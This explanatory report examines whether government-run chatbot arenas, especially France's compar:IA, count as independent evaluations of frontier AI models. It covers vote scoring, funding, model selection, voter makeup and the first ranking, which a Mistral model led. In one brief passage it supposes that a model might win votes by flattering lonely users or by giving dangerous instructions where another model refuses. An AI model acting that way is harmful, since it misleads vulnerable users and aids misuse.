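# Government-run AI model arenas as independent evaluations of frontier models

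## How arenas rank models and what independent evaluation requires

An AI model arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The operator uses the votes to publish a ranking of models, called a leaderboard. The format spread from Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley and other American universities opened in 2023. Chatbot Arena has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Governments run arenas too. A team inside the French administration built compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024 and published its first ranking in November 2025 (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., *compar:IA*, 2026).

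People may well take a ranking with a government's name on it for an independent evaluation, which assumes two things: that votes show which model is best, and that nobody with a stake in the result could distort it. Either assumption can be wrong while the other holds, so a neutral office can measure the wrong thing, and a company with many conflicts of interest can measure the right thing fairly well.

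Both claims matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art and argues that people understand the newest capabilities least.

### The blind vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the procedure that compar:IA later adapted. A visitor types a question on any subject. The software picks two models, sends the question to both, and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. If neither is clearly better, the visitor continues the conversation before voting for one side, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

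Arenas hide the models' names so that people don't vote for a brand. A chatbot may still reveal its own name, so the Chatbot Arena team used a keyword filter to discard conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking also excludes votes cast after the names are revealed and votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves.

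The sequence on compar:IA is nearly the same. Users can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, and the ranking uses both. When the site shows the models' names, it also shows an estimate of the energy the answers consumed.

Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten. They reasoned that a crowd of strangers will never share one grading scale, whereas almost anyone can say which of two answers they like better. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 such votes. The drawback of this simple method is that a single vote carries very little information. It does not show how much better the winner was, or whether either answer was correct.

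### From votes to scores

A heap of pairwise results is not yet a ranking. In February 2026 compar:IA offered 104 models, which makes 5,356 possible pairs, and any one visitor sees only a few of them. To get from the heap to a single ordered list, both arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives each model i one strength score, b_i, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

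P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

When two models have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of winning. As the gap grows, the higher-scoring model's probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. A score therefore only places a model relative to the others on the same board, and a rise in the score does not by itself prove that the model has improved.

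The software estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With two models, this can be done by hand. Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes against B. If A's true chance of winning is P, the probability of that record is proportional to P^600 × (1 − P)^400, which peaks at P = 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives b_A − b_B = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Leaderboards usually convert this difference to the Elo scale used in chess, where it equals 400 × log10(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. A 70-point lead therefore means that people preferred A only six times out of ten.

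With many models, the software fits all the scores together, so A's score also depends on votes between other models. If A beats B by 60–40 and B beats C by 60–40, the gaps add up to 141 points, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. This makes it practical to rank a hundred models, but it relies on an assumption about people's preferences. C may be strong exactly where A is weak, so that the real figure is 50%, and one number per model cannot express that. Chiang and colleagues accept this limitation and compute their margins of error by a method that stays valid when the formula is only roughly right. The score is then the best single-number summary of more complicated preferences.

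With 1,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the standard error of a model's winning share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 47% to 53%, which is about ±22 points on the Elo-style scale. That is easily enough precision to distinguish a 60–40 favourite from an equal, but not to reliably detect a gap of 10 points, which corresponds to a winning share of 51.4%. Precision grows only with the square root of the number of votes, so ±11 points takes 4,000 votes and ±5 takes about 18,500. These margins cover only chance error. The calculation assumes that the votes are honest, independent of one another, and cast by the people whose opinions the arena is meant to measure.

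The operator also has several decisions to make along the way, and they can move models up or down:

- **Ties.** Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues give ties a probability of their own that varies from pair to pair, and report a much closer fit to the data.
- **Pairing.** Chatbot Arena showed closely matched pairs more often, because those are the hardest to separate. It then gave less weight to votes on the pairs it had shown most, so that the scores describe an imaginary tournament in which all pairs meet equally often.
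- **The rating system.** Chatbot Arena originally used Elo proper, which has settings for how drastically one result moves the ranking. Researchers behind the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warn that rankings can depend on such details of implementation.

An arena must also choose how to present its ranks. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now gives every model a unique rank and shows the uncertainty separately as a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst place the model could hold. The same votes might produce a five-way tie for first under the older rule and a single first-place model under the newer one, and newspapers will report that model as the winner.

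### Preference, capability and harm

An evaluation may measure what people prefer, what a model can do, or what harm it could cause. A blind vote measures preferences directly, but evaluators have to infer capability or harm from it, and the inference is sometimes weak.

Official testers treat this as the first thing to settle. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), public bodies from nine countries and the European Union ask evaluators to define, before running anything, the exact concept they intend to measure, and then to justify the claim that their test measures it. The technical name for that match is construct validity. By this standard the team behind compar:IA has been candid. Termignon and colleagues write that their ranking reflects users' relative preferences and not performance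 on particular tasks, and they describe its main role as exploratory and educational, "not a formal benchmark". (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers.)

There is still a decent case for using preference as a proxy for capability. Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a tactful letter or a clear explanation, has no answer key. Benchmark questions also leak into training data over time, so a high score may reflect little more than memorization, while an arena receives new questions every day. Chiang and colleagues also found that their crowd's votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

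Arena voters can reward only what they can recognize. A person who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, so a fluent mistake may look as good to them as the truth. The harder the question, the fewer visitors can judge the answers. If the question is easy and both models are right, voters have to choose based on something else, perhaps tone or layout. Capability testers adjust prompts and settings until a model performs at its best, a process they call elicitation, because a clumsy prompt may hide an ability that the model has. This isn't possible in an arena, where the prompts are whatever visitors type.

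The gap between arena rankings and independent evaluation is even wider for harm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse (such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon), unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Researchers study such risks with methods very different from voting. In red-teaming, testers try to break through a model's safeguards. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the model and without it, for example using only an internet search.

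Voters may even favor behavior that an auditor would mark down. If a user asks two models for help with something dangerous, and one refuses while the other gives working instructions, the user will probably vote for the instructions. A model that flatters lonely people might also win votes for doing so. Chatbot Arena's operators used an automatic filter to flag unsafe conversations, about 3% of requests. This is sensible for a public website, but testers of dangerous capabilities would most want to study those conversations, with experts to grade the answers.

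Benchmarks have the same problem. Attendees at a discussion summarised by Britain's AI Security Institute noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, citing performance on public benchmarks as an example. A model that scores well in chemistry is more capable than one that scores poorly, but how much more dangerous it is depends on its safeguards and who is using it.

### What existing standards demand of a tester

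Long before AI, testing laboratories and inspection firms had to deal with testers who had a stake in the results, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes rules for both kinds of organisation. The laboratory standard is ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). It defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", meaning that conflicts of interest either do not exist or have been resolved so that they do not affect the work. A laboratory must continually look for relationships that could threaten its impartiality. According to the standard, common sources of such relationships are ownership, governance, management, personnel, shared resources, finances, contracts and marketing. A laboratory may have these relationships, but it must be able to demonstrate how it removes or minimises the risk.

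That document takes its definition of impartiality from an older standard but deletes "independence" from the list of near-synonyms. The deletion is significant because a tester with interests in the outcome can still be impartial if it handles them properly, but it isn't independent.

The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, turns this distinction into categories. In March 2026, ISO (2026) published a new edition that reduced the types of inspection body from three to two, Type A and Type non-A. According to its introduction, reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), the type reflects the level of independence, while the impartiality rules apply equally to all inspection bodies. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, lists the conditions for Type A. A Type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain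 the things it inspects, or competing things. It may not belong to a legal entity that does so, or have links to one, through common owners, shared board appointees or a common boss, that could influence the outcome. A body that cannot meet these conditions may still inspect as Type non-A if it keeps inspection properly separate from its other activities.

Governments would find the Type A conditions awkward because states buy chatbots and civil servants use them. NATA adds that the "parties involved", from whom a Type A body must be independent, now include purchasers and regulators. On a literal reading, an evaluation unit inside a ministry that buys or uses AI would fall short of Type A, even if its superiors had no way to influence the results. The standard allows harmless links between the tester and the buyer only where they are separate legal entities. The questions behind these rules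 also apply to arenas, though the comparison is loose because ISO wrote the standard for trained inspectors who check whether an item meets requirements, which an arena's volunteers don't do.

### Five questions about independence

Together with the recent work on AI auditing, the standards suggest five things to ask of any evaluator:

1. Who controls it?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who chooses the models and the methods?
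4. Who decides what it publishes?
5. Who can check the result?

Control comes mostly through ownership and appointments, as in ISO's list, but it also extends to the careers of the staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they examine, and that people who move between an AI company and an audit firm observe a cooling-off period. They do not count a company's internal audit department as independent.

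An evaluator's payment must not depend on its findings. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule necessary but too weak, since an auditor may still worry about the next contract. Accountants have a rule of thumb that a single client should not supply more than 10 or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the companies pay into a common fund instead. Developers also have leverage through access, because one that lets an evaluator see a model before release can decline to do so next time. Public funding removes the dependence on the companies' money, though not necessarily on their goodwill, and it means that a government pays the evaluator.

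An evaluator can do most to shape a result, without falsifying anything, through its choice of models and methods. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors set their own metrics and criteria for success, and not merely confirm an approach the company has already picked. They also favour pre-registration, the scientific practice of writing down the questions, measures and criteria before the results are known. In an arena, the equivalent decisions include which models enter, in which version, how often each one appears, and what system prompt it receives (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's question, which can change its answers). An operator could fix and publish all these decisions before counting any votes.

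ISO's inspection rules are less helpful on publishing findings. They assume a paying client and treat what the inspector learns as confidential unless the client agrees otherwise. A public evaluator owes its findings to the public, and the risk is that it might omit some. Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI evaluator softened or withheld bad news. They propose giving companies a set occasion to correct factual errors, recording their objections, and leaving the conclusions to the auditor. Ideally, the same arrangement would apply to a minister's office.

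Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. Arenas can meet part of this standard. LMArena released the code behind its leaderboards as *Arena-Rank*, and a few lines of it turn a public file of votes into a ranking. Outsiders can check the arithmetic by recomputing the ranking, but this doesn't tell them which votes the operator left out of the file or whether the model behind the website was the same one that customers buy. On the second point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and advises evaluators to record the provider, the version and the settings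 along with full logs.

### Developers on one side, governments on the other

Each of the five questions needs to be asked about both developers and government, because an evaluator can be independent of one but not the other. An evaluator is independent of developers if it does not rely on the companies it tests for money, access or approval. It is independent of government if officials with an interest in the result cannot shape what it tests, how it scores the answers or what it publishes. A commercial arena may be independent of government but sell services to AI companies, while a ministry's arena may take no money from AI companies but belong to a government that wants a national firm to rank first.

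Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both commercial and political influence, and they would leave most audits to private organisations under public supervision. This is partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and the technology changes faster than governments do. That concern is strong for audits that go deep into a company's systems, but much weaker for an arena, which needs web developers and a statistician or two. They also argue that governments already regulate AI, and that spreading oversight across institutions with different incentives keeps any one of them from holding too much power over it. This second reason applies fully to arenas. They do not trust a purely private system either, and would have governments set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

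A state can also create a tester and then let it operate independently, as Germany did for consumer goods. The federal parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in December 1964. According to DW's *German Consumer Watchdog Turns 40*, business lobbied hard against the idea, and the Federation of German Industries argued that advertising already kept consumers adequately informed. The foundation's staff buy products anonymously in shops and send them to outside laboratories, which test them to the foundation's specifications. An AI tester could similarly pay for an ordinary account instead of accepting a special one from the developer. The foundation publishes its results in magazines and on a website that carry no advertisements. A supervisory board of seven appoints the executive and oversees its work.

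Two thirds of Germans trust the foundation's results, but even it has some weaknesses when judged by the five questions. Industry holds six of the eighteen seats on an advisory council that can veto a planned test. The foundation earns most of its income from magazines and books, but the magazine Monocle reports that brands that score well pay to advertise their results. Some of the foundation's income therefore comes from companies it tests, and only from those that did well, which is close to the link between findings and payment that AI auditors hope to avoid.

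## France's compar:IA: control, funding and choice of models

Compar:IA started as a response to a shortage of French training data, and the ranking came later. According to Termignon and colleagues, the original aim was to give language model developers easier access to French text while respecting copyright. French made up only 0.16% of the text on which Meta trained Llama 2, and about 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection from the team behind Chatbot Arena. Companies with popular chatbots presumably hold plenty of French conversations, but outsiders can rarely access them. An arena could supply such data because its users type questions and judge the answers, and a public body can publish both.

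DINUM, France's interministerial directorate for digital affairs, operates compar:IA jointly with the Ministry of Culture. The project is what the French administration calls a "State startup", hosted by DINUM's beta.gouv.fr programme. The programme uses startup methods in the civil service, with a small team that builds a rough version, watches how people use it and keeps changing it. The first version of compar:IA reused Chatbot Arena's code, and the team reworked it as traffic grew.

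The government therefore controls compar:IA directly. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025), which keeps a registry of open digital projects, lists the ministry as the platform's owner. Germany put a foundation with its own supervisory board between the state and its consumer tests, but Termignon and colleagues describe no similar body for compar:IA. They also report no case of a minister or senior official asking for a different result. Such a request remains possible under this arrangement, and outsiders have to rely on the team's good conduct and on what they could detect in the published data.

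### Two aims, neither of them evaluation

compar:IA has two official aims. The first is to teach people about generative AI and its problems. The French Ministry of Culture presents the arena as a free tool for doing this, and urges visitors not to trust the answers of a single AI. The second is to collect French questions and preferences and give them away, so that companies and universities can train better models. The operators judge their success by participation, public awareness, the quality of the datasets and how much others reuse them. The platform could do well on most of these measures even if its ranking were quite wrong.

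The aims help evaluation in some ways. Blind comparison suits both teaching and testing, and a team that wants others to reuse its data has a reason to keep the data clean. But a teacher would choose pairs of models whose answers visibly differ, while an evaluator learns most from closely matched models. An evaluator would also want to know who the voters are, and asking about that puts casual visitors off.

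Releasing the votes as training data creates a more awkward conflict. Developers can download them, learn what compar:IA's users like, and tune a model to produce it. Memorising old questions gains little because the questions change every day, but users' tastes probably change more slowly. In an October 2025 survey of people who had requested the data, which received 25 replies, the most common use was model training, at 32%, compared with 20% for evaluation. A model that improves its ranking this way may have become more useful to French speakers, which is what the ministry wants, or it may only have learned the preferences of one website's visitors, and its rise would look the same in either case.

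Termignon and colleagues also hope that the variety of models on the site will challenge the belief that a few dominant systems define the state of the art. A culture ministry can reasonably want this, but it is a view about how the comparison should come out, and the people who hold it also choose the models. An independent evaluator would normally try to keep such a view from influencing the design.

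### Who pays

Arena operators have to pay for every answer the models generate. The team began with free credits from Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Scaleway and OVH. Google and Microsoft develop their own models, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's. Hugging Face is best known as a website where developers share models, while Scaleway and OVH are French cloud companies that rent out computers for running models.

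Gifts like these could affect a ranking without anyone asking for a favour. Credits from a cloud company usually cover only the models it sells, so the arena gets those for free and has to pay for any others. A small team with no budget for model responses would tend to offer the free models. It would also hesitate to upset a donor that could decline to renew. Termignon and colleagues thank the donors by name but don't report what each gave, which models the credits covered or when they ran out. The donors may therefore have partly shaped the choice of models behind the votes from that period, though nothing in the paper suggests that they tried to.

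The platform now pays for its own access, buying answers by the token (a fragment of a word) from intermediaries such as OpenRouter and Hugging Face, which was previously a donor. The stated reasons for the change include predictable costs and independence from "ad hoc credit allocations". This is a clear improvement by the standards for testers, and it resembles Stiftung Warentest's practice of buying products in ordinary shops. Using an intermediary may also prevent developers from giving the arena's requests special treatment, if they cannot distinguish them from other requests.

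It is also cheap. The 600,000 questions that users had typed by February 2026 would have needed about 1.2 million answers. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, those answers would cost $12,000. Long conversations cost more because the model has to process the earlier text again at every turn. But even a bill ten times larger would be small for a government, and less than the salaries of a team of developers and designers, so a public arena has no financial need to accept help from the companies it ranks.

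The project still depends on the state. DINUM and the ministry funded it, though Termignon and colleagues do not give the amounts. Under the beta.gouv.fr method, sponsors decide every six months whether to reinvest in a State startup, based on its measured impact. This is a sensible way to avoid funding services that nobody uses, but it makes an evaluator closely dependent on officials who belong to the government whose interests the ranking affects. The more ordinary danger is that the team concentrates on increasing the numbers that secure the next six months of funding, such as visitors and votes, and neglects duller work like checking that every model runs under the same conditions.

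The ministry answers to outside auditors for its own conduct. The Court of Auditors, which examines French public spending, published a rapid audit of AI at the Ministry of Culture on 24 September 2026. According to *IA / Ministère de la culture* (Burnod, 2026), the audit set out to assess the ministry's capacity in AI and recommended moving from a strategy of intention to one of execution. To check the ranking, an auditor would instead have to recompute the scores, buy the same models separately, and compare their answers with the ones compar:IA's visitors saw.

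### Which models get in

In March 2025, the French Ministry of Culture advertised more than 15 models on compar:IA. By February 2026 there were 104, and by October the ministry counted more than 115 in its published data, though that figure may include models no longer on offer. Of the 104, 29 were proprietary, meaning that the developer does not release the trained parameters. The other 75 were open-weight or open-source, so anyone could download them.

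The compar:IA team chooses the models. The French Ministry of Culture lists the criteria as popularity, diversity and relevance to users, with particular attention to open weights and a range of sizes. These criteria are good for showing the public what exists, but they are loose rules for a contest. A model can qualify by being popular or by being unlike the popular ones, so the team could justify including or leaving out almost any model. A stricter rule might require the arena to add every general-purpose model from a published list of developers within 30 days of release, and to give a reason for each exception.

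The arena should have a rule for when it adds new models, because the timing can favour one company over another even if nobody alters the votes. Suppose two firms release equally good models in the same week, and the arena adds one immediately and the other four months later. For those four months the second firm competes with its previous model, and a reader of the ranking would conclude that the firm has fallen behind.

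The criteria do not mention capability. The ministry invites visitors to test the latest AI, but its interest in small and open models broadens the list. A compact model that runs on a laptop is useful to show a class, but it is not among the most capable systems. Because the team buys access on the open market, it can test a model only once the developer has put it on sale. Systems that a company uses internally or shows only to selected partners cannot appear, so an arena like this cannot be used to warn people about a model before its release.

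The models on compar:IA also differ from the products most visitors know. The team tries to avoid models that search the web or call other software while answering. The ministry explains that products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity combine a "raw" model with other components, including some that fetch current information. Removing those components makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also leaves out much of what people now use AI for. A high ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the full product would perform with a search engine or a set of files to work on.

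Even with the components removed, the models have not always competed on equal terms. For a time, the open-weight models ran with no system prompt, while the proprietary ones typically came with default instructions from their makers. Termignon and colleagues think this may have put the open models at a disadvantage. They noticed it most clearly with a model called Chocolatine, which performed comparably only after they wrote a system prompt for it. They published the problem and have since made their policy more consistent, but the older votes remain in the data. The bias would have worked against the models the ministry wanted to promote, which suggests that it was an oversight rather than deliberate.

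### Advice from the companies

The paper's acknowledgements thank people at several AI developers for feedback, expertise and discussion. They include Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, the leading French developer, and staff of Google, Meta, Cohere, AI21 and Liquid AI. Mistral's name is the most likely to draw suspicion, because a French model led the first ranking.

The list shows that the operators were in contact with companies whose models an arena might rank, but not that any company influenced the choice of models, saw results early or paid for anything. It also includes the research institutes Inria and CNRS, the national library, UNESCO and dozens of others. A team that wanted to build a useful dataset of French conversations would naturally talk to the people who train models on such data. Shivalika Singh, one of the two people named at Cohere, is also the first author of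 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique of LMArena that the compar:IA paper cites. Some of the advice may well have made the platform harder to game.

Still, under the ISO standards a tester should account for contact of this kind, and the acknowledgement does so only partly because it leaves out who advised on what. Help with a privacy filter is harmless, but advice on system prompts or on which version of a model to list could change a score. Nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic appears among the advisers, so any advantage from the advice went to only some competitors. The team could resolve most of these concerns by publishing a log of its dealings with developers and offering all of them the same chance to comment.

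### How many votes, and whose

The platform's size depends on whether one counts only votes or also reactions, of which a visitor can leave several in one sitting. Termignon and colleagues put the total in February 2026 at over 250,000 preference votes, but in one passage they give the same number for votes and reactions combined, which fits the other figures better. A profile of the platform from the same month, compar:IA's *ComparIA*, gives about 127,000 votes. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*, a list of its public files, showed 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions in June, or about 242,000 combined.

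Other counts are inconsistent. The arena's home page showed 226,277 votes in June, fewer than February's total but far more than the votes file contained at the time. By October the French Ministry of Culture had merged its files into a single dataset with about 208,000 "human preferences". The team removes some conversations before publication and seems to have changed how it counts, so the discrepancies may have an innocent explanation. A cautious estimate for mid-2026 is 150,000 votes on whole conversations and about 240,000 judgements of all kinds.

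The 149,000 votes are a respectable number for a public service in French, but spread over 104 models they average only about 28 for each possible pair, and the ranking depends on the Bradley–Terry model to pool them. The public files in June held 410,000 conversations, so only about 36% led to a vote, and people who vote may differ from those who don't.

Little is known about either group. More than 300,000 people had visited by February 2026, and about 89% of what they wrote was in French. They need no account and receive no payment, and the site does not collect their age, education, profession or location. This protects privacy and keeps the site open to beginners, but it also prevents the standard correction for an unrepresentative sample. A polling firm that reaches too many students can give each student less weight only because it knows which respondents are students. Compar:IA has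 only short-term session identifiers, which cannot even establish how many different people voted.

Schools probably account for a good share of the arena's use. The Académie de Paris, the capital's education authority, recommends it to teachers for explaining the strengths and limits of chatbots. The compar:IA team has created a workshop called Les Duels de l'IA, in which groups discuss competing answers, and more than 1,400 potential facilitators have signed up for the materials. The largest channel is PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills. It has put compar:IA into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the arena that way in 2026.

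That is five times the number of visitors the platform had attracted in its first sixteen months. If one student in ten cast a single vote, the course would add 150,000 votes, about as many as the whole file contained in June. The October total shows no increase on that scale, but even a fraction of it could shift the ranking from reflecting the preferences of curious adults towards reflecting those of students doing an exercise. Nobody could separate the two groups afterwards, because the votes carry no label.

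Science and technology make up 17.7% of the subject labels and education 14.3%, which the compar:IA paper suggests may reflect heavy use in teaching. Law and health each account for less than 4%. Professionals have good reason to stay away, since anything they type may end up in a public dataset, and the paper warns against using the ranking to judge professional performance. Conversations average roughly one and a half questions. Some visitors probably have no real task and are testing the models with a riddle or a question about French culture.

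### What outsiders can check

compar:IA does best on openness. Its software is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone inspect, copy and run it, and its data are under Etalab 2.0, the French government's standard open licence. The conversation file that compar:IA (2026) released in January 2026 contains nearly 400,000 pairs. The one restriction is that people may not train other models on the answers of proprietary models and some open-weight ones, though they may analyse those answers.

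Because the conversations are public as well as the votes, researchers can do more than recompute the scores. They can read what voters saw and check, for instance, whether the winning answers were more accurate or only longer. The merged dataset also records each answer's length, delay and topic, so outsiders could directly test Termignon and colleagues' concern that visitors reward fast models regardless of content. Officials who invented votes on a large scale would also have to invent plausible conversations to go with them, which is harder than altering a table of scores.

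Before each public release, the team uses a language model to find conversations that contain personal or sensitive information, then removes them along with their votes and reactions. This excludes about 5% of conversations. The full set is available on Hugging Face only to researchers who request access. People include personal details in job applications and health questions more often than in riddles, so the missing conversations are unlikely to be a random sample. The effect on the ranking is probably small, and researchers with access to the full set could measure it.

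Other gaps are harder to close because the operators themselves lack the necessary information. When they send a question to a proprietary model, they cannot confirm that the model alone produced the answer, without hidden routing or extra processing. With open models, a hosting company can save money through quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits and may lower its quality. The team tries to avoid heavily compressed versions, but some suppliers do not disclose the compression. A developer's model could then fall in the ranking because a hosting company compressed it, and the public data would show only that people liked the answers less.

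The vote data doesn't record why the team added one model and passed over another. The code shows how the software is meant to choose pairs of models, but readers have to trust that the live site runs the same version. The Digital Public Goods Alliance recognised compar:IA in November 2025, but that status concerns the project's openness, and the registry marks compar:IA's usage figures as self-reported.

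It is unclear how many people have examined compar:IA's data and code. By February 2026, 778 users had requested the data on Hugging Face, and others could download it from the government's portal without asking. code.gouv.fr's *betagouv / ComparIA* recorded 16 forks, or copies of the code by other developers, in June. Two outside researchers reviewed the paper before its release, one from Aarhus University in Denmark and one from OpenEuroLLM, a project that builds open European models. The ministry worked on the ranking with PEReN, a government unit that supplies technical expertise to digital regulators, so the team's first collaborators on the scores were also French state employees.

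## The first compar:IA ranking, led by a French model

The compar:IA team published its first ranking in early November 2025. Mistral Medium 3.1, from the Paris company Mistral AI, came first, ahead of two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. aivancity, a French school of AI that criticised the exercise, reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max and DeepSeek's V3 came next. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was seventh, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the top ten.

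The French government ran the ranking and a French model led it, so people were bound to wonder about favouritism. Mistral's model may instead have come first because it is better in French, or because casual visitors enjoy how it writes.

The team has kept updating the ranking, and compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* gives scores for 112 models as of 16 June 2026. By then Mistral Medium 3.1 had slipped to second, seven points behind a newer model. These are some of the entries:

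| Place | Model | Score | Approximate range of places (95%) | Appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proprietary model from December 2025, apparently Google's | 1153 | 1–8 | 3,320 |
| 2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1146 | 1–9 | 5,604 |
| 3 | Open-weight Mistral model from December 2025 | 1137 | 1–14 | 4,368 |
| 4 | Apparently Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1134 | 1–16 | 3,081 |
| 6 | Anthropic's highest entry, from February 2026 | 1130 | 1–23 | 4,267 |
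| 9 | Apparently Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1119 | 2–26 | 6,362 |
| 18 | OpenAI's highest entry, from March 2026 | 1103 | 4–28 | 2,551 |
| 29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1076 | 16–43 | 4,677 |
| 57 | GPT-OSS-120B | 1019 | 45–73 | 3,148 |

If the ranking uses the usual chess-style scale, a seven-point gap means voters would choose the leader over Mistral Medium 3.1 about 51% of the time, and either model could be first within the margins of error. The gap to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 70 points, so voters would prefer the Mistral model six times out of ten, and Claude's place outside the top ten looks solid.

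The board is also partly a historical record, because it pools every vote since October 2024 and keeps old models on the list. Mistral AI was already replacing Mistral Medium 3.1 when the model held second place in June. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025) lists a release date of 12 August 2025 and a deprecation date of 22 May 2026.

GPT-OSS-120B fell from seventh to 57th in seven months. Newly released models cannot account for all of that, since 27 of the 56 models above it in June came out before November 2025. Some of those 27 may have joined the arena late, but GPT-OSS-120B may also have had a lucky start, since the first ranking came only three months after its release. Mistral Medium 3.1 was just as new in November, so its high rank could have been luck too. But it stayed near the top through thousands more votes, which makes luck a poor explanation.

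### The method built with PEReN

The team developed its scoring method with PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise for digital regulation. They chose the Bradley–Terry model over ranking AI models by the share of comparisons they win. According to compar:IA, ranking by win rate would give a perfect score to a model that had won three matches out of three, despite almost no evidence, and would count a win over a weak opponent as much as a win over a strong one.

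According to compar:IA's profile of its datasets, a vote enters the file only when the visitor has left no reactions to single messages, so the same opinion should not count twice. But someone who dislikes a model's tone may mark it down four times in one conversation, which is much weaker evidence than four people doing so once each. Treating those four reactions as separate matches would make the margins of error too narrow.

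Judging by the June totals, the method seems to merge or drop many votes and reactions. The 112 models appeared 293,176 times in total, and each comparison involves two models, so the ranking uses about 146,600 comparisons. The public files that month held roughly 242,000 votes and reactions. Ties may explain part of the difference.

Anyone with such questions can check the calculation. When the ranking came out, the user simon-inta, apparently a member of the team, posted it on the forum Hacker News with links to the data and to a notebook that reproduces the scores. The post's title, which survives in a copy on frontpage, gave the total as 180,000 French votes, a figure that probably included reactions.

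### Many votes, few per pair

Termignon and colleagues report 250,000 votes in February 2026. Across 104 models, that averages about 4,800 appearances per model but only about 47 votes per possible pair. The June table has even fewer, with about 24 comparisons per pair.

With 47 votes between two evenly matched models, the 95% interval for either model's win rate runs from about 36% to 64%. That is roughly 100 points in either direction on the chess-style scale, while the top 30 models in June were all within 84 points of one another. Head-to-head results between two leading models therefore provide almost no evidence of which is better. Pooling a model's results against all opponents narrows the margin considerably. For Mistral Medium 3.1, with 5,604 appearances, chance error alone is about nine points in either direction.

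The counts behind these averages also vary widely. Models joined at different times, and some have left. A 405-billion-parameter Meta model from July 2024 had appeared 7,937 times by June, and a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI only 65 times. Some pairs must have met hundreds of times, while others were never on the site at the same time, so their scores can be compared only through common opponents.

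That connection depends on voters' tastes staying the same. If curious adults cast most of the votes in 2024 and school pupils cast many of them in 2026, an old model's score would reflect the adults' preferences and a new model's score would reflect the pupils'. The formula would still place both models on one scale, and its margins of error would not account for the change.

Release date explains only part of the difference in how often models appeared. Mistral Medium 3.1 appeared more often than any other model released since July 2025, and nearly five times as often as a DeepSeek model from the same month. The site may have temporarily withdrawn some models or selected some more often. Extra appearances make a Bradley–Terry score more precise but don't raise it on average. Mistral's model therefore has a more reliable score than most of its rivals.

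### Technical problems that could move the scores

The unequal conditions that Termignon and colleagues admit cast doubt on Mistral's win only if they helped its model against the main rivals.

The early lack of system prompts probably lowered the rankings of open-weight models. If the problem lasted beyond August 2025, Mistral Medium 3.1, which is proprietary, would have benefited against open-weight rivals, but not against Google's Gemini models or Claude, which are also proprietary. Writing special prompts for individual models had limits as a fix. The team wrote one for Chocolatine, but two models from its developer ranked 109th and 111th in June.

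Open-weight models may also rank lower because some hosting companies run compressed copies of them. Another Mistral model, with 675 billion parameters, came third in June despite this risk. Proprietary models may gain from processing that the arena's operators cannot detect.

Response speed favours quick models over those that reason at length before replying. This may have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, which belong to Google's faster, cheaper line. The effect should be modest, since compar:IA displays the two answers together once both are ready, so the visitor cannot easily tell which model caused the wait. The operators still think differences in speed may affect how closely people pay attention.

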